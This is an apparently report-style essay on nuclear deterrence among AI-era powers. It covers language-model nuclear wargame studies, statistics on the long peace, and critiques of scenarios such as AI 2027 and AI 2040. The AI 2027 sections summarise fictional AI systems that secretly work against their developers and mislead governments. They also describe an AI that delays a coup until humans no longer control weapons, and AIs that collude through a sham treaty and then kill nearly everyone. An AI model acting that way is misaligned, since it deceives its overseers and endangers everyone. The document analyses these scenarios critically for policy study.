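Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in nuclear crises by having language models play the leaders. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model played one game against a copy of itself and the rest against the other two models. On each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

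At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in the disputed area, in 95 percent of the games.

| Share of its games in which the model reached each level | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strikes on cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear action with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

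GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, and its opponents did not adjust. In one game Gemini identified GPT-5.2's habit of threatening stronger action than it took and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. This is some evidence against the hope that AI advisers will misjudge rivals less than people do, at least when a rival changes its behaviour.

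The high rate of nuclear use is weaker evidence about real decisions because the rules rewarded it. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. Threatening to destroy cities gained little territory until a player had used a tactical weapon, so players had a reason to use one. The rules tracked territory and military strength but not civilian deaths, which leaves out most of D. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence.

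Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

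Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models alone do not explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The scoring rules and the pressure that built up over successive turns probably explain much of the rest.

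The models were also inconsistent. All five runs of the same crisis question gave the same answer in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models advising North Korea chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers, compared with 10 percent for those advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may partly reflect the two countries' real policies. The test was limited to five fixed options, with no chance to negotiate or ask for more information, and no human experts answered the same questions for comparison.

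An earlier experiment suggests that a model's training matters more than the fact that it is an AI. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five older models each run eight imaginary nations for two simulated weeks, and told them that their actions had real consequences. All five tended to build up their armed forces. Four of the models had been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.21 percent of their actions, and two of them never launched any. In a version of GPT-4 without that training, which justified one strike with "We have it! Let's use it", the figure was about 7 percent.

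Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and developers have since replaced all five models. The comparison is still relevant to automated states, because armed forces could train their own systems or remove the restraints from existing ones. A rival trying to work out what could deter such a system would learn little from tests of the public version.

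## What the long peace among nuclear powers shows

Since 1945 no two great powers have fought an all-out war, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period in a 1986 article, "The Long Peace". Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel note in *After the Hemoclysm* that he meant a relative peace. The same four decades had brought "the greatest accumulation of armaments the world has ever known", along with long limited wars. Gaddis was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided unlimited war despite so many provocations. Kenneth Waltz attributed the peace to nuclear weapons and to there being only two great powers.

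Nuclear-armed states have fought each other, though. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the river between their countries. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) reports that the fighting killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war. In May 2025 the same two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days, and India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan.

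Nuclear powers have sometimes fought each other, but every fight so far has stayed limited. Whether that would continue among superintelligent powers depends on how much the limits were due to luck, how much they were due to nuclear weapons, and whether their causes would still be present.

### Whether war has declined

A few peaceful decades are weak evidence of a trend, because rare wars cause most of the deaths. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*).

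*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. It used the Correlates of War data, which list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as "large".

| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
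| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset's later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), describes how he simulated many alternative histories in which the causes of war never changed. Each history kept the wars' real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. Under the same assumption, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any given century is about 43 percent. The peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018).

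The 62 percent is the chance that a quiet stretch turns up somewhere in a history, and the chance that one particular stretch is so quiet is much smaller. The Correlates of War data count 38 interstate wars since 1946. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, five or fewer large ones would occur only about 6 percent of the time. Someone can fairly use this smaller figure if they had a reason to expect a change in 1945, such as the atomic bomb, but not if they picked that year because the following years were quiet. Even 6 percent is slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

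Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for when the pattern of battle deaths changed. Their method uses the sizes of all 95 wars rather than only the largest, so it can detect a change among ordinary wars. They found that the pattern probably changed, most likely in 1950. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as those before it. Hjort added that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also found a change around 1950, and others around 1910, the 1830s and 1994.

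Spagat and colleagues think the Correlates of War data hide part of the decline. For the nineteenth century, the data include only wars between powers that Britain or France recognised as states, so they list no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the past look more peaceful than it was. In a different list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, Spagat and colleagues found that wars began much less often after 1950. The evidence remained strong for wars of above-median size, and grew stronger when they divided deaths by world population.

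Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population. Population has grown so fast that the division almost always makes violence appear to fall, and there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Better military medicine also exaggerates the decline, since many soldiers who would once have died now survive their wounds.

Interstate wars have probably become smaller, and perhaps rarer, since about 1950. There is much weaker evidence that the very largest wars have become less likely, and those are the ones that matter for a world of several superintelligent powers. Clauset, Walter and colleagues found that from one year to the next, a war is about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times milder. Large civil wars tend to calm down, but wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. A peace that allows small wars therefore depends on something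 stopping them from growing.

### Whether nuclear weapons kept the peace

The break in 1950 came soon after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but the trend studies cover wars among all kinds of states and cannot show what caused it. Political scientists have therefore compared pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, concluded from yearly data on pairs of states that the odds of war fall sharply when both have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and war become more likely when only one does.

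Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed the data from an earlier study. They noted that its results implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, and traced this figure to a computational error. Such errors are easy to make with data of this kind, because if one group contains no wars, the best-fitting estimate of how much safer it is has no upper limit, and software may return almost any enormous number. Using methods they considered better, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

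The raw counts show why the answer depends so much on the method. Rauchhaus's data include 805 yearly observations of pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons, and none of these pairs went to war in those years. The other 455,000 or so observations include 62 wars. At that rate, we would expect about a tenth of a war in 805 observations, so finding none is unsurprising. The table shows how the result changes with the risk of war that nuclear pairs would have faced without the bomb.

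| Annual chance of war for a pair without the bomb | Wars expected in 805 observations | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014% (the average of the other pairs) | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1% | 8 | 0.03% |

The peace among nuclear powers is strong evidence that something restrained them if the right comparison is a pair of bitter rivals, but it is no evidence about nuclear weapons if the right comparison is the average pair of countries. Bailo and Goldsmith argue that most pairs in studies of this kind are irrelevant because they would never fight, like Botswana and Costa Rica. But 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs they counted between 1954 and 2010 had no recorded conflict either, and some, such as Britain and France, were allies. (The total is above today's 36 because it includes South Africa, which once had a few weapons.) Removing the friendly pairs leaves a few rivalries, and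 nobody can know what those countries would have done without the bomb.

Nuclear states might not have fought one another even without nuclear weapons. Conventional war between great powers is extremely destructive, and Bell and Miller (2013) point out that most nuclear states are far apart.

Close study of single crises has not settled whether nuclear weapons prevent major wars. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear caution best explains why the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan did not become a full-scale war. India's army chief at the time said that Indian troops avoided crossing the line dividing Kashmir mainly because the government wanted international support. Another scholar finds his explanation implausible, because an election was approaching and the public was angry, and attributes India's restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith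 conclude that the available evidence is not enough to decide between these explanations.

### Smaller wars and wars by proxy

Nuclear weapons may also make small wars more likely. If two states are confident that neither would start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a limited war. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Rauchhaus found support for it, but Bell and Miller did not find support after accounting for how often each pair of states had fought before getting nuclear weapons.

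Bailo and Goldsmith tested the paradox with a method called synthetic control. For India and Pakistan, they combined other pairs of states into an artificial pair that resembled the real one before both had the bomb, and used it to estimate what would have happened without nuclear weapons. They did the same for China and India and for North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three cases fitted the paradox.

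Researchers may disagree partly because they count different kinds of conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, included indirect conflicts, a limited form that earlier studies had overlooked, and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in them. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to strengthen this tendency. A power with a large lead in AI might win proxy wars easily, so it would start more of them while still avoiding any invasion of a nuclear-armed rival. The great powers would then remain at peace with each other, but smaller countries would suffer from the proxy wars.

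### Other explanations

Cunen told Apollon that the more a country trades with others, the lower its risk of war. But *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, which re-examined an earlier study with interstate war as the outcome, found no such effect. Trade is also a poor explanation for the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, the most dangerous pair of the Cold War, because they traded little.

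Democracies rarely fight each other, which may help to explain peace between the United States, Britain and France. This pattern cannot explain peace between Washington and Moscow, or between Moscow and Beijing. Among superintelligent powers, it would help keep the peace only between democracies.

**Norms and war-weariness.** People may have come to see war as shameful or stupid after 1945. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tracks how often books used the word "anti-war" from 1823 to 2003, and treats changes in that rate and in battle deaths as signs of one underlying process. Because it assumes this link, it cannot show that attitudes reduced the killing. Weariness alone is a weak explanation, since Europe was weary after 1918 and still went to war in 1939. Weariness should also fade as the people who remember a great war die, but the peace has outlasted most of them.

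**Two-power rivalry.** In *Back to the Future* (1990), Mearsheimer predicted that major crises and war in Europe would become markedly more likely if the Cold War ended and several powers replaced the two blocs. War returned to Europe, first in Yugoslavia and later in Ukraine, but the great powers have not fought each other directly in the 35 years since the Soviet Union collapsed. So two-power rivalry cannot fully explain the long peace, though a period with one clearly strongest state is a poor test of a world with several equal powers.

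Nuclear weapons remain the explanation that best fits the restraint between the pairs of powers most likely to fight, because those pairs traded little, at least one side was usually undemocratic, and the restraint outlasted the Cold War. This evidence is a pattern in a few cases, and the memory of two world wars, or luck, could also explain much of it. Europe's great powers went 43 years without fighting each other, from 1871 to 1914, before nuclear weapons existed.

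### How much 77 years can prove

Suppose that the risk of nuclear war is the same every year. If the annual risk is x, the chance of no nuclear war in T years is (1 − x)^T. The highest risk that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record is close to

3 ÷ T

If we count from 1949, when two states first had the bomb, T is 77, so the upper bound is about 4 percent a year. The table shows what different risks would mean.

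| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of none in the past 77 years | Chance of none in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 90% |
| 1% | 46% | 37% |
| 2% | 21% | 13% |
| 4% | 4% | 2% |

The long peace since 1949 is strong evidence against a risk of 4 percent a year, but it does little to distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent. Someone who thought these two equally likely in 1949 should now give the lower one a probability of about two-thirds. The chance of peace lasting a century is 37 percent if the risk is 1 percent a year and about 90 percent if it is 0.1 percent.

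The risk of nuclear war has certainly not been constant. It was probably much higher in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s, and we cannot tell from an average over the whole period how dangerous the next crisis would be.

### Survivors and near-accidents

Survivorship bias makes the record look even more reassuring. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 2 percent annual risk of nuclear war, about 210 would get through 77 years without one. If war killed all the historians in the other worlds, every remaining historian would see an unbroken peace, however high the risk had been.

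Survivorship bias is smaller if some people survive a nuclear war. If a war left a tenth as many people to study the record, and every person counts equally, about 73 percent of people in worlds with a 2 percent risk of war a year would still look back on a clean record, against 99 percent in worlds with a 0.1 percent risk. A clean record would then favour the lower risk only slightly. Without correcting for the bias, the figures are 21 and 93 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way, but the bias always makes the peace weaker evidence of safety.

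Near-accidents are less subject to this problem because people survive to study them. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped calm him. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered it.

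How much such incidents change the estimate depends on how close each came to war. If each of these two had one chance in ten of ending in nuclear war, the world had an 81 percent chance of getting through both, and together they would account for a risk of about 0.26 percent a year, averaged over 77 years. If each had one chance in three, the figures would be 44 percent and about 0.9 percent. Nobody can measure those chances. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. So near-accidents can mean that the safeguards worked, or that they nearly failed. But anyone who thinks that even one incident was as close as it looked cannot accept the lowest estimates of risk.

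### Whether the same conditions would hold among AI powers

Military technology changed slowly enough during the long peace that governments had years to adapt to each major new weapon. Between about 1950 and 1990 they came through roughly five large shifts: hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles, missile submarines, missiles with several warheads, and highly accurate guidance. If such shifts cause most of the danger, the number of trials is five rather than 77. Five trials without war cannot rule out a risk as high as 45 percent per shift, because even at that risk the chance of getting through all five would be about 5 percent (0.55^5). If AI made military technology advance ten times as fast, such a shift might come about once a year. At a 5 percent risk each time, the chance of avoiding war through ten shifts would be about 60 percent.

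Faster change would also leave less time to learn from mistakes. Spagat and colleagues argue that the Korean War taught both sides caution. North Korea tried to conquer the South, the American-led coalition then tried to conquer the North, and after both attempts ended in catastrophe, each side settled for containing the other. Spagat and colleagues also cite research showing that the war came perilously close to going nuclear, and quote an American commander who said his side had never considered limited warfare beforehand. AI powers would have these lessons from the start, but they would still have to learn which uses of cyberattacks, drones or sabotage an enemy would tolerate, and a dispute that lasted days would give them little chance to do so.

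**Countable weapons.** For decades, each side could count the other's weapons using satellites and treaty inspectors, so each had a fair idea of what would happen if it attacked. Outsiders can count data centres too, but they can miss better algorithms (see the section on sabotage). AI would probably weaken this condition most, though inspectors with access to computers might restore part of it.

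The long peace among nuclear powers has involved only a few dangerous pairs, and most of the evidence comes from one of them, the United States and the Soviet Union. Another two or three powers of equal strength would add untested pairs, and the record is only limited evidence about those.

**Survivable forces.** The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other openly even in the 1950s, when both relied on weapons that a first strike could destroy. That is somewhat reassuring if AI makes weapons vulnerable again, but the period lasted only about a decade, and Jervis thought that leaders had failed to see how much they could gain by striking first. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models the same situation and finds that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, presumably because governments avoid small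 fights that might set off a nuclear strike. If the model is right, border clashes and limited wars would become rarer when states lost forces that could survive a first strike, and observers might at first take this as evidence of stability even as nuclear war became more likely.

The people who made decisions throughout the period feared nuclear war and remembered cities in ruins. In both near-accidents a person had time to doubt information from equipment or a colleague, and in the 1983 case he was right to doubt the equipment. AI might judge such warnings better or worse than a person, for the reasons given earlier. Machines made the final decision in none of the recorded cases, so the record can't be used to estimate how often they would be wrong.

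## How published AI futures explain peace between rival powers

Published scenarios often have the United States and China build superintelligence, arm against each other and then stop short of war. The mechanisms described so far make it possible to check how each story gets there. Five questions cover most of the ground:

- What attack has to be prevented, and what prevents it?
- What could the victim still destroy after being attacked?
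- Does the author show that this ability survives the technology in the story?
- What happens to weaker powers and to countries outside the bargain?
- What keeps the peace while the balance is changing?

An author can explain peace between rival powers convincingly without relying on nuclear retaliation. An enforceable treaty would also work, but the author then has to explain why both sides would sign it and why neither could break it.

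### *AI 2027*: the race ending

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is secretly working against it. DeepCent is two months behind, and China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, while American companies have 70 percent. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep using the model, and the story splits into two endings.

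In the race ending, the committee continues AI development. By November, China's leader understands that more advanced AI could let the United States easily overthrow his government, and he offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. The Americans refuse because they think they are winning. This is close to the setting in which Powell's theory predicts preventive war, since power is shifting fast and no promise about the future is believable. Chinese hawks have already urged action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. But China does not attack, and the story does not explain why.

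During 2028 the AI systems on both sides persuade their governments that the other side is preparing terrible weapons, including an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Both countries build robot factories and arm quickly. A footnote lists possible American weapons, including undersea drones that would find and follow enemy submarines and attack them all at once. The footnote's rough guess is that this might take a few thousand drones. That is too few to search the open ocean, which by the earlier arithmetic would take about 7,600 drones even if each could detect a submarine 50 kilometres away. It might be plenty to follow China's six missile submarines from port, if the drones could keep up and China could not remove them from its own waters.

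By 2029 both sides have new missile interceptors and new missiles that are harder to intercept. The scenario leaves unclear whether either could still retaliate after a first strike. The two governments then agree to stop arming and to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. In fact, Consensus-1 serves the American and Chinese AI systems, which have goals of their own and would rather not fight each other. It kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

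The clearest argument about deterrence in this ending concerns the AI and the people who use it. OpenBrain's system could plausibly launch a coup in late 2027 but waits, because people still control nuclear weapons and most physical equipment and might stop it for good. It loses almost nothing by waiting a few years. AI 2027 explains more carefully why an AI would avoid a risky attack on people than why China would avoid one on the United States.

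### *AI 2027*: the slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts off the suspect model, builds safer ones and loses its lead. The president responds by moving most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as China. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. AI 2027 cites the paper that proposed MAIM at this point. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but the two governments don't trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

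Each side keeps trying to sabotage the other's work. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on China, slow DeepCent by about 25 percent in late 2027 and 40 percent by February 2028. China tolerates this, as players did in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described.

In February the American AI tells the president he can do nothing, race until the US can crush China, or make a deal. It warns that racing could lead to nuclear war. He chooses to race, hoping that China will not fight or that the two sides can make a deal before a war goes nuclear. Peace over the next five months depends on this gamble succeeding, and the scenario stipulates that it does.

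In July the AI systems negotiate a treaty. DeepCent's system secretly admits to OpenBrain's that it cares nothing for China. The two agree to divide the resources in space roughly according to their power, with most going to the American system. To enforce the treaty, they design a new system, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to uphold it, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. China's leaders see only a decoy treaty that appears to give them almost everything they want.

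This is a serious answer to the problem that no authority can make a state keep its promises. Once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win "a tough civil war" against its own machines. According to the scenario, inspectors need not find every chip.

A rough count shows when this protection begins. Suppose that power is proportional to computing, and that the United States has 50 units and China 10, in line with the story's percentages. If a share f of America's chips enforces the treaty, a president who breaks it commands the rest, and faces the converted chips as well as China's. He still has the stronger side when

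50(1 − f) > 50f + 10

This holds until f reaches 40 percent. In the story the replacement chips are only "a significant minority" by October, three months after the deal, so China could still be exposed. Both sides convert at the same pace and replace the most important chips first, which partly resolves this difficulty. The better explanation for American restraint is that the White House knows about the real treaty and has no reason to break a bargain that favours it.

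China's government falls less than two years after the treaty. Around 2030 its AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup aided by drones leads to elections. Similar events follow in other countries, and a world government forms under United Nations branding but American control. The treaty therefore prevents war by helping to end the multipolar world. This may be a plausible forecast, but other powers that understood such a treaty would have little reason to accept it.

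Russia, which lags far behind in AI, hints at "strategic countermeasures" in early 2028, but the story does not mention them again. Russia's warheads could still destroy American cities then, unless someone had found a way to stop them. The story also simplifies the contest by giving each country one leading AI project. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead has two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. A treaty between governments would then also have to bind companies that might not trust each other.

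### Whether *AI 2027* underrates defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, replied in a 2025 essay, *My response to AI 2027*. His main objection is that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. In the race ending, most diseases have cures by 2029. Buterin argues that a world with such technology could also clean its indoor air, detect new diseases early and protect people against them. He also expects cybersecurity to favour the defender in the long run. He still supports slowing AI down, but he thinks better defences weaken the case for letting one well-meaning power dominate.

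*AI 2027* accepts part of this. A footnote cites Garfinkel and Dafoe's model as a reason to expect that better AI will eventually favour cyberdefence. In the story, American cyberattacks on China still become more effective as both sides' AI improves. *AI 2027* attributes this to the growing American lead, which the model leaves out because it assumes both sides' investments grow together.

Buterin's argument is weaker than it looks against the attack of 2030. By then Consensus-1 advises governments, runs the factories and has largely captured the media. People could not rely on air filters and disease detectors that it had made or controlled. The defences work only if somebody else can build and check them, so several independent powers, each with its own AI, must still exist. Good defence would help a world of several powers to last, but it cannot create one. These measures also would not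 stop a nuclear missile, which a state behind in AI can still threaten to launch.

### *AI 2040*: a treaty with hostages

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, whose Plan A is a scenario of what the group thinks should happen. In the story, Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence for a decade. The announcement says it would have arrived in 2030 if they had not acted. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors as wanting a deal "between all major world powers", with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, at its most basic, as an arms control deal.

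Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to Plan A, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AI Futures Project has not endorsed his account. The deal he describes has to be safe for each side even if the other cheats as much as it can. The two governments first take joint control of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They then locate the existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides inspect.

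The authors estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. They assume that China would hide the other 1.5 percent and use it to train the most dangerous military AI it could, and calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. Neither ending of *AI 2027* contains as careful an argument about what a cheater could do.

The margin is thin, however. The deal begins around the end of the 2020s, and the authors speculate that people could trust AI fully around 2040, so a secret project would have about a decade. If inspectors missed 5 percent of the chips, and the time needed fell in proportion, the project would need three years instead of ten. Better algorithms would reduce that time further. Alexander acknowledges that deals of this kind become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a few scattered computers.

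The two countries also agree to raise the permitted level of AI together and to limit AI-driven growth to zones that both sides watch, because small differences in growth compound. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Even growth rates of 100 and 90 percent would produce a gap of about 1.7 times, so inspectors would have to measure growth quite precisely.

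Alexander writes that a country nine times bigger could "easily crush" its rival. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but nuclear weapons still protect Russia. He may be assuming that rapid growth would let a country build missile defences and sensors good enough to neutralise those weapons. If so, Plan A's rules on growth depend on a claim about nuclear forces that he does not defend in his account.

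### Threatening each other's computers

Plan A's main threat is called mutually assured compute destruction, meaning that either government could wreck the other's AI computing if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes off-switches held by the rival and data centres in places such as Mongolia and Canada. MAIM rests on the hope that existing vulnerability will be enough, whereas Kokotajlo would build the vulnerability into the treaty. The interview has separate chapters on cheating and on whether the threat would work, so it is unfair to say that he simply assumes it would.

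They need the threat because, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a breakdown of the deal would bring a much faster and more dangerous race to superintelligence than if the two countries had never signed. Forethought says this risk matters little to someone who thinks extinction is 99 percent likely without a deal, but a lot to someone who puts it at 10 percent.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman gives a 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 percent a year. If every such failure led to a race with a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, and success removed the danger, the total risk would be about 43 percent. That is much lower than 99 percent but much higher than 10 percent. A threat that reliably stopped the race after a breakdown would make the deal attractive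 to both kinds of reader.

Such a threat works best if both sides would lose equally. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that China might gain from crippling everyone's computers if its economy depended on them less than America's did. Suppose the two economies are equal, and losing the computers would destroy 80 percent of America's output and 50 percent of China's. China's economy would then be two and a half times as large as America's. Each government would therefore have a reason to become less dependent on computers than its rival, which would be a new kind of arms race. Nuclear weapons would still restrain the stronger survivor if they worked without the ruined data centres.

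The critique also objects that the plan describes the stalemate in detail but gives no procedure for making joint decisions. The two governments would have to agree every year on how capable AI may become and what counts as cheating. A threat to destroy computers is a blunt way to settle disagreements over these questions, because if the only penalty is economic ruin, a government could break a minor rule and expect its rival to let it pass.

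### Who holds the nuclear weapons, and who has a vote

Plan A gives AI systems the final say over the most dangerous powers of government once everyone is very sure that the systems share human aims. People would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons could reduce accidents and reckless attacks, but its effect on deterrence depends on what the AI would do after a real attack. If it would retaliate, the old threat remains, but rivals have to believe the AI would carry it out. If it would never kill millions of people in revenge, the threat of retaliation no longer deters anyone, and peace depends on every nuclear state having handed its weapons to a similar AI. A single state that kept control of its own weapons could then threaten all the others. Alexander does not say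 which of these the authors intend, and governments would want to know before they gave up control.

In his account, other countries follow the rules as observers with almost no vote, in exchange for data centres on their land, access to AI and a share of the new wealth. He adds that the deal does not strictly need them because no other country can do much with AI. Even if that may be true of the race to superintelligence, Russia has more warheads in its stockpile than the United States or China. If the American and Chinese economies grew many times over while Russia remained an observer, it would have the reasons to fear disarmament that the earlier sections described. Britain, France, India and the other nuclear states would also have to decide whether to trust an AI with their weapons.

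Friedman thinks Washington and Beijing would struggle to agree on a deal. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, and he argues that Washington would probably reject these concessions. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Inspections can show what each side is doing, but the two sides would still have to agree on who should be ahead. Alexander replies that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. That explains why China would sign, but America's reason for giving up its lead depends on a president whom Plan A assumes to be wise. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement adds that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably take over its AI companies first.

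### Slower and more scattered futures

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios. Two of them start from decentralised AI but end very differently. In *A bright winter*, slower progress brings wide access, trust and resilience. In *Decentralised mayhem*, open systems get out of control, cyberattacks spread and the public turns against the technology. Part of the difference is whether defenders keep up with attackers, which the section on scale discusses. Judging which future is more likely requires an estimate of whether they will, and the two scenarios cannot provide one.

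CFG also lists the baseline assumptions behind a scenario. In one set, AI hits a hard ceiling because developers run out of good data and AI agents keep struggling with long tasks. Nobody would then build superintelligent submarine hunters, so today's nuclear balance would probably continue, with today's risks. This explains peace by assuming that the new danger never arises. A hard ceiling looks less likely after the progress of 2026, when models took over simulated networks that earlier models had failed to take over less than a year before.

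*AI Pathways* (2025), from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes new technologies, describes two hopeful routes to 2035. One is "Tool AI", in which societies prefer powerful systems that people can control to general AI that acts on its own. The other follows Buterin's idea of speeding up defensive and decentralised technology.

The Tool AI pathway requires every major power to keep forgoing a technology that could give it an advantage. A government that suspected a rival of secretly building it would face the same problem that hidden chips pose for Plan A, so the pathway needs either a similar treaty or a reason why the suspicion would not arise. The defensive pathway relies on deterrence by denial. Good vaccines, secure software and widely spread production would make many attacks less worthwhile. They would not by themselves protect silos or submarines, and a very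 effective missile shield, though defensive, would frighten the other powers.

### The answers side by side

The last column covers *A bright winter* and Tool AI together, and its answers follow from the assumption that AI stays well short of superintelligence.

| | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown | *AI 2040: Plan A* | Slower futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack to be prevented** | War between the United States and China | The same, or an American drive to crush China | A race to superintelligence, open or secret | The wars that threaten today |
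| **What the victim could still destroy** | Not stated, though both sides have new missiles | Not stated, though China makes vague threats | The rival's computers, and its cities while people control the missiles | Probably what it could destroy now |
| **Whether the author shows that this survives** | No | No, a treaty-enforcing AI takes its place | Partly, since Alexander's account covers hidden chips but not submarines | Follows from the limits on AI |
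| **Weaker and outside powers** | They watch in horror and die with everyone else | They join an American-led world government | Observers with almost no vote | Wider access to AI |
| **What keeps the peace in transition** | Unexplained restraint, then a sham treaty | A gamble, then gradual replacement of chips | Inspections, matched growth and threats to computers | Slow change |
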